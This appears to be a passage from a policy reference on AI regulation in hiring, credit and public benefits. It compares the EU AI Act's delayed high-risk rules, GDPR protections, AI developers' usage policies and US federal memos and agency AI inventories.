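European equality law already bans discrimination in hiring, whatever software an employer uses. What the delay postpones is the duty to look for it.

### How a use becomes high-risk

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. In employment, they include filtering applications, evaluating candidates and targeting job advertisements, a stage that New York's audits don't cover. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the list also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

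Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, defines that purpose as the use described in the developer's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A vendor therefore cannot advertise a tool for ranking candidates and then classify it as a general writing assistant.

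The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to publish guidelines on these categories by February 2, 2026. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19, and its website still listed them as a draft in September. Even the final version will not bind courts. The draft limits the credit category to essential services. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), mortgages and bank accounts qualify but premium credit cards don't.

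The high-risk category for benefits includes checks on whether people are entitled to what they receive, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page. A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore probably be high-risk. The exception for fraud detection would not cover it, because that exception applies only to credit. Colorado's law, by contrast, excludes fraud-prevention technology more broadly. The Commission says the benefits category does not include software that only assigns claims to officials, because such software does not evaluate the claims.

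### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system can escape the high-risk category even if its use is on the list. It must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, of which it must meet at least one:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already done.
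3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The third condition could cover software that checks whether recruiters have been rejecting women more often than men. None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. In data-protection law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, finances, health or similar traits.

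If a tool scores the suitability of the software engineer from the start of this reference from 0 to 100, it is always high-risk, because such a score is profiling. Extracting the engineer's skills into a table may be exempt, since the law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Freshfields adds that a component is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. If the same product then ranks applicants by the extracted skills, the exemption should fail, because leaving out an SQL qualification would affect the ranking. Summaries are the hardest to classify. A list of past jobs seems preparatory, but a summary that calls the engineer "a weak communicator" evaluates a personal trait and is arguably profiling.

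Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, adding a recruiter at the end of the hiring process does not by itself exempt a tool from the high-risk rules. Angene (2026) makes the same point in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* about tools that materially influence a person's decision. The guidelines are stricter on this point than California's rules, which an employer can avoid through genuine human involvement.

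The developer decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. This creates a record of the decision, whereas an employer under New York's law can decide privately that its tool needs no audit. But the 2026 amendments removed the summary of the developer's reasons from the database entry, so outsiders will see which condition the developer relies on but not why.

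### From a general-purpose model to an employer

Suppose one company develops a general-purpose language model, a vendor builds a hiring tool on it, and an employer uses the tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, each will have different duties:

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, tell the vendor about its abilities and limits, and agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor will get |
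| Vendor | Manage risks, check data for bias, design the tool for human oversight, assess and register it, and monitor it after sale |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, appoint trained overseers, monitor the tool, keep its logs, and inform staff and applicants |

The model developer's documentation duties already apply, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The requirement for a written agreement between the developer and the vendor is among the postponed rules. The agreement will matter to the vendor because it cannot otherwise find out much about a model it rents. Developers that release a general-purpose model under an open-source licence will also need such an agreement, although the Act exempts other free and open-source components.

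An employer that skips the vendor and screens résumés with a general-purpose chatbot takes on the vendor's duties as well as its own, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's developer must then provide technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer would have to prove that the system complies, with little information about how it works. Colorado's law creates a similar problem for deployers that ignore a chatbot's terms of use.

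DLA Piper (2026) interprets the draft guidelines to mean that a broadly marketed system is presumed to have high-risk purposes unless the developer consistently excludes them in all its documents. A company that promotes its chatbot to recruiters might therefore be responsible for it as a high-risk system, even if its terms of service ban use in hiring.

The Commission's AI Office generally enforces the rules for a hiring tool if the same corporate group made both the tool and the model it runs on. Otherwise, a national authority does.

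### Checking data and testing for bias

From December 2027, a high-risk system's training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must examine the data for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination or otherwise harm people's rights, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases.

This rule suits a conventional scoring model better than a hiring tool built on a language model, because the tool's vendor usually can't inspect the model's training text or check whether it represents applicants fairly. If a system is developed without training a model, the data rules apply only to test data. It is unclear whether a vendor that only writes prompts for someone else's model can rely on that provision, but it can do the testing well either way.

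Testing for bias conflicts with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. An employer that doesn't know applicants' ethnicity can't compare selection rates between ethnic groups. The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026 the exception has also covered deployers, and developers of other systems, when bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

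The data must be strictly necessary, meaning that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The company must also secure the data, restrict and record access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

The first condition favours matched-pair audits, because invented résumés contain nobody's personal data. But these audits cannot reveal disparate impact among real applicants, so a company has a good argument for collecting real data for an outcome audit. Other conditions complicate that audit. Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop an employer from giving applicants' ethnicity to the vendor or an outside auditor. If a company deletes the data after one correction, it also has to collect new data when the developer replaces the model.

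The wider exception does not require anyone to test, so an employer that would rather not know whether its tool disadvantages disabled applicants can choose not to test.

### Oversight, impact assessments and explanations

A vendor will have to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority, and the Act names automation bias as something those overseers should be aware of. It does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors they catch, even though people in the University of Washington experiment mostly followed biased advice. The 2026 amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff who use AI. Organisations must now support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that they reach any particular level.

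Some deployers must also write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system. It describes how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt, so a supermarket chain that uses AI to screen thousands of job applicants does not need an assessment.

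The deployer sends the results of its assessment to the national authority. If it has already covered some of the questions in a data-protection assessment, the 2026 amendments let it refer to that assessment or copy parts of it. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it may encourage deployers to treat discrimination as a subtopic of privacy. The Act doesn't require deployers to consult the people affected, and it sets no level of risk at which they must abandon a system.

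The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly harms them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without this information, people cannot challenge unfair decisions about credit or jobs. A deployer that uses a language model may struggle to give an accurate explanation, as under Colorado's draft rules.

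The date when people can start using this right is uncertain. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start date as August 2, 2026, and the amendments did not change it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a court would probably conclude that applicants have to wait until then.

### Who checks the developer

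Developers of AI systems for hiring, credit and benefits assess their own compliance. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can require an outside assessor. New York's law, despite its weaknesses, requires an independent auditor.

Self-assessment is cheaper and can start earlier in a product's development, but the company with the most to lose from a bad result chooses the tests and judges the answers. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards, so the protection depends on how often they ask and whether they have staff who can recognise a poor bias test. New York's enforcement record gives reason to doubt that authorities will ask often enough or have the staff they need.

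### What already applies: social scoring and SCHUFA

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, of which social scoring is the most relevant to public services. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. It applies to companies as well as governments.

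A benefits office that investigated claimants because of their social media posts or complaints from neighbours could break this rule. Smart Check would be much harder to challenge, because its inputs, such as assets and past benefits, were obviously connected to welfare. Most ordinary credit scores, which use people's debts to predict whether they will repay, should also remain legal. The ban stops some extreme systems but does little about scores that use relevant-looking data and are wrong more often for one group.

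Article 22 of the GDPR provides a broader protection by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally demand human intervention and contest the result.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended this protection in a case against SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law would not fully protect the woman, because SCHUFA would not count as making the decision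 and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose software scores job applicants. Workday's defence in California, that employers make the decisions, is similar to SCHUFA's. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, so an applicant would want to know how often an employer interviews people with low scores. The ruling does not cover a score that has only a small influence on a decision, and it gives individuals rights without requiring anyone to compare results across groups. Until December 2027, however, it offers European applicants more practical protection than the AI Act's high-risk rules do.

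### The arguments over delay

The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities. The law presumes that a system that meets the standards complies with the corresponding duties. Without them, a vendor must guess what a "sufficiently representative" dataset is, and may have to redo its work when the standard appears. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law's implementation, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

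Other critics think the amendments did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same burden, delayed until 2027.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities opposed the Commission's original plan to drop registration for systems that claim the exemption, because developers might then claim the exemption too freely. Lawmakers kept registration in a shorter form. Equality bodies, the public agencies that help victims of discrimination, have a different concern. Under the amended Act, their requests for a system's documents go through the market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay, but a slow authority could hold up an investigation. Equality bodies keep any powers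 under other laws to ask a company directly, though these vary by country.

The case for waiting for standards is reasonable, since rushed compliance would have produced a lot of paperwork of doubtful value. But it does not justify exempting older private systems indefinitely, because vendors can apply the standards to existing tools once the standards exist. Lawmakers could have given private employers a deadline like the one for public authorities.

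### How developers will measure unfairness

The Act requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it or set a threshold like the four-fifths rule. The standards are supposed to supply this detail, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work. The rest, including those on data and bias, were still in development.

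Early evidence suggests that organisations need the help. For a December 2025 report, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed people who develop and use high-risk systems. It found that many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Even Amsterdam, which was better prepared than most, did not notice that Smart Check wrongly flagged parents more often.

Smart Check's original nationality gap looked less than half as large on Amsterdam's chosen measure as on another common one. If the standard on bias lets developers choose their own measure, those that assess their own products would naturally prefer the one that shows the smaller gap. The standard should at least require developers to publish results on more than one measure, along with the number of people in each group.

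## Limits set by AI developers and by governments on their own use

Developers can restrict how customers use their models, and governments can restrict how their own offices use AI, without waiting for new laws. Such limits can take effect sooner than the EU's postponed rules, but the developer or government that set them can also relax them quickly.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require

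All three companies let customers use their models in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and public benefits, as long as a person is involved. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that harm people's rights "without human supervision" in areas such as employment and social welfare. Supervision is arguably a weaker condition than review, because a manager can supervise the software without checking any of its decisions.

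Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed. It requires a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation to review it meaningfully before anyone acts on it. This requirement covers screening and ranking job applicants as well as final decisions. The customer must also tell the applicant that it used AI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Review | Meaningful review by a qualified person | Supervision |
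| Duty to tell the person | No | Yes, but without naming the model | No |
| Duty to compare results between groups | No | No | No |
| Main exceptions | Approved partners, case by case | Internal summaries, some favourable decisions, some government contracts | Uses whose public benefits substantially outweigh the harm |

Anthropic also bans discriminatory practices, but a customer that doesn't compare its results across groups may not know it is discriminating. The exception for internal summaries leaves a gap like the one in Colorado's law, because a faulty summary can lead to a refusal without triggering the review and disclosure requirements.

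OpenAI separately prohibits evaluating people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", with no exception for human review. Read literally, this could rule out a tool that rates an applicant's communication skills. OpenAI probably does not intend to ban all such scoring, since it allows employment decisions with human review, but it does not specify in the policy which kinds are allowed.

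### From bans to conditions

An earlier Anthropic policy looked stricter than the current one, because it prohibited automated decisions about people's employability and their eligibility for leases and home loans. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* later limited the company's requirements for high-risk uses to output that consumers see, so an employer that screened résumés internally could argue that it needed no human review. The current policy removes that argument by listing screening and ranking.

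An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* listed automated decisions in employment, housing and social welfare as prohibited uses, without mentioning human supervision. In December 2024, Google limited the prohibition to decisions made without such supervision, but its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the new version as simpler language with no new policies. If that is right, Google had not treated the old wording as a complete ban. The change may also matter less than it seems, because customers could already argue that a decision was not "automated" if a recruiter approved it.

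### How a developer could detect a breach

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor how customers use their models and can cut off those that break the rules. Google enforces its rules with automated systems and human reviewers and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page. The page's examples of misuse include fraud and privacy violations but not unfair decisions about jobs or benefits.

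Unfair decisions are harder to detect than most of those examples, because the developer sees the request and the answer but not what the customer does next. A request to score a résumé looks the same whether a recruiter then spends ten minutes on the application or software rejects it at once. Speed can be a clue, because nobody has reviewed the scores if a customer requests 5,000 of them overnight and has the same model write the rejection letters seconds later. Without such a clue, the developer would have to ask the customer for evidence, such as how often reviewers changed the result. None of the three policies requires customers to keep such records.

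Applicants can't easily report a breach of a developer's rules. Anthropic's rules require the employer to disclose that it used AI, but it need not say which model, so a rejected applicant would not know which developer to contact. A customer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers also avoids monitoring by the developer.

On these policy and enforcement pages, the companies describe no case in which they penalised a customer over an unfair decision about a job, loan or benefit. Customers may be complying, or the companies may not be finding the breaches. Outside researchers could help look for breaches, but OpenAI's policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. The policy's section on training other models allows evaluation and benchmarking, so a matched-pair audit is probably acceptable, but OpenAI should say so explicitly.

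### Two federal memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies within the US government, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo known as M-24-10. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The table compares what agencies must do under each memo when AI could significantly affect people's rights or access to services.

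| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for disparities | Compare performance across demographic groups, check for proxies and reduce harmful disparities | Test before use and assess effects on civil rights, with no express duty to compare groups |
| Affected communities | Consult them, including underserved communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
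| Notice of an adverse decision | Tell the person that AI contributed to it | No such duty |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | No general duty, but pilots should offer a choice when possible |
| Appeals | Offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Waivers | Allowed if a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Allowed on the same grounds |
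| Duty to stop | Stop using a system that does not comply, or if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Stop using a system that does not comply, or if the agency cannot properly reduce its risks |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find the continuity more striking than the changes, because the duty to stop and most of the structure survived a change of president. Friedler contributed to the first memo, so she is partly assessing her own work, but the texts support the finding. The cuts still matter for marginalised groups. An agency can now test whether a system is accurate overall without checking whether it makes more mistakes with migrants. Claimants can still appeal a refusal, but they may not know that a model contributed to it, and so may not think to question the model.

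Both memos apply only when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. M-25-21 lists uses that are presumed to meet this test, including decisions on benefits, loans and public housing. The list also includes detecting benefit fraud, which Colorado's law excludes. But the presumption has become easier to overcome. Under the 2024 memo, only an agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use was not covered. The officer had to complete a documented risk assessment first and tell OMB within 30 days of deciding. Now another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the decision if it asks.

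The 2025 memo also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum requirements if the chief AI officer approves them, though agencies should still follow the requirements where practicable. Pilots can still do harm, as Amsterdam's did when it led to needless investigations.

The duty to stop depends on agencies enforcing it on themselves. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant would struggle to enforce it in court.

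### What agencies reported in 2026

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells most agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculates an increase of 105% from 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%. The two articles probably used different versions of the 2024 total. Neither figure measures growth in actual use well. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects it had previously left out.

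Agencies classed about 12% of the uses, or roughly 430, as high-impact, which means they must meet the minimum requirements. They ruled out another 110 that the memo presumes to be high-impact. Many agencies said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That is easier to establish and would also cover a summary that influences an official.

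Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using their high-impact systems. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and found a mixture of compliance, reclassification and silence:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact systems in use. It retired four others or moved them back to development.
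- The State Department retired one system. Its entries for the other two did not describe an appeal process.
- The Department of Energy reclassified its two high-impact systems in use as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.
- The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a system, and had not met all the requirements for the one high-impact system it was using.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, among others, had not published updated inventories.

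The duty to stop therefore seems to have had some effect, although agencies may have retired some of these systems for other reasons. The inventories don't show whether anyone tested the remaining systems well, because a completed entry can describe a poor test.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. National Law Review reports that the National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". But an agency that reclassifies a system doesn't need a waiver, and reclassification is usually easier because a waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB and a yearly renewal. Anyone monitoring the policy therefore needs to count the reclassified systems as well as the waivers.

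### Registers that depend on self-reporting

The federal inventory and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, which includes Smart Check, are public registers that list the algorithms a government uses and what it uses them for. A register can help a claimant learn that a benefits office uses a model, and help journalists and researchers choose which systems to investigate. But it lists only what agencies report, usually without results for each group.

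Uses of general-purpose chatbots are especially easy to miss. According to OMB's deputy director for management, more than three quarters of the larger federal agencies have given at least 10,000 employees access to one. Some agencies list these products in a separate inventory of commercial AI, but an entry that names a chatbot will not show that an office has begun using it to assess claims.

New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools each year under Local Law 35. On August 27, 2026, the State Comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how the city governs its use of AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that the city still had no complete inventory, because it relied on agencies to report their own tools, and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The city also had no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

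The city had only partly carried out each of the Comptroller's three 2023 recommendations. The news site Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. A spokesperson for the city's technology office pointed out that the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. As NASA's figures show, a longer list may reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both, and it doesn't reveal what has been left out.

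The City Council ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and handle complaints. Over the summer, City Hall said that the work was under way and that the budget included six positions. To find unreported tools, the office could compare agencies' lists with their software contracts and payments.

### New Zealand's advice on involving Māori

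The New Zealand Government's *Bias, discrimination, fairness, equity and GenAI* advises public agencies to involve Māori (the country's Indigenous people) and other community partners "at the appropriate level". It also recommends diverse teams, prompts written to reduce bias, and regular checks of the model's output.

In its worked example, an official uses generative AI to gather information for deciding who should get priority for support. The official should check the information against authoritative sources and ask an expert, members of the community concerned, or both whether it is correct and unbiased. Community members may notice errors that an official would miss, such as a wrong assumption about who cares for children in an extended family.

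The page lists no penalty for an agency that ignores this advice. Because the official may ask an expert instead, an agency can follow the example without speaking to anyone from the community. The official in the example finds no problem and goes ahead, so agencies get no guidance on what to do if Māori partners object. M-24-10 was firmer on this point, since an agency was not supposed to use AI in a given way if feedback showed that doing so would do more harm than good.

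Advice can still help officials who want to act fairly but don't know how, and an agency can adopt it without a legal dispute over definitions. It helps least in offices that are short of time or don't think they have a problem, and the risk is greatest in those offices.

### When to ban and when to set conditions

The best argument for banning AI from a decision is that the conditions usually placed on its use are hard to meet and check. Human review is the main condition in all three developers' policies, yet people in the University of Washington experiment mostly followed biased advice. A ban also protects people who would never appeal. The EU bans some social scoring, and Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, even with human review.

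Decisions can still be unfair after AI is banned. American employers in the Bertrand and Mullainathan experiment favoured White-sounding names without using AI, and Amsterdam returned to biased caseworkers when it stopped using its model. The 2024 memo let an agency withdraw the human alternative if it would be less fair, and the 2025 memo requires agencies to assess the effects of "using or not using AI". A ban can also deny help to people who need it, such as claimants who wait months for a decision because an office has too few staff.

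Anthropic's policy contains a useful compromise. Where the law permits, a customer may grant or continue a public benefit without human review, but a person must review any refusal, reduction or conditional approval. An invented example shows what this can achieve. An office receives claims from 400 eligible migrants and 400 other eligible people. Caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 10% of each group. The office then lets a model approve the clearest claims and sends the rest to caseworkers, who wrongly refuse 20% of them because they are harder:

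| | Migrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants | 400 | 400 |
| Wrongly refused without the model | 40 | 40 |
| Approved at once by the model | 240 | 350 |
| Sent to caseworkers | 160 | 50 |
| Wrongly refused with the model | 32 | 10 |

Wrong refusals fall from 80 to 42, and both groups are better off. But migrants, whose records are more often incomplete, are now more than three times as likely as others to be wrongly refused, and 40% of them wait for a caseworker, compared with 12.5% of the others. A ban would restore equality but lead to 38 more wrong refusals. It would be better to keep the model and use the time it saves on migrants' claims, for example by helping people find missing documents. To know that this extra help was necessary, the office would have to compare the two groups, which none of the three developers' policies requires. It would also have to check for wrong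 approvals, because a claimant may later have to repay the money.

The compromise does not work as well for jobs, and Anthropic does not extend it to them. Approving one person's benefit rarely takes anything from another claimant, but an employer with five interview places who favours one applicant must pass over another. An easily approved loan can also hurt a borrower who cannot repay it.

A sensible default is to forbid AI from refusing or reducing something a person depends on until the deployer has tested the AI against the existing process and measured the results for each group. Where a mistake could do severe and irreversible harm, as in asylum decisions, the ban should also cover recommendations to refuse until there is good evidence that reviewers catch the model's errors. If the AI fails these tests, the deployer should stop using it and publish the error rates of the human process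 that remains.
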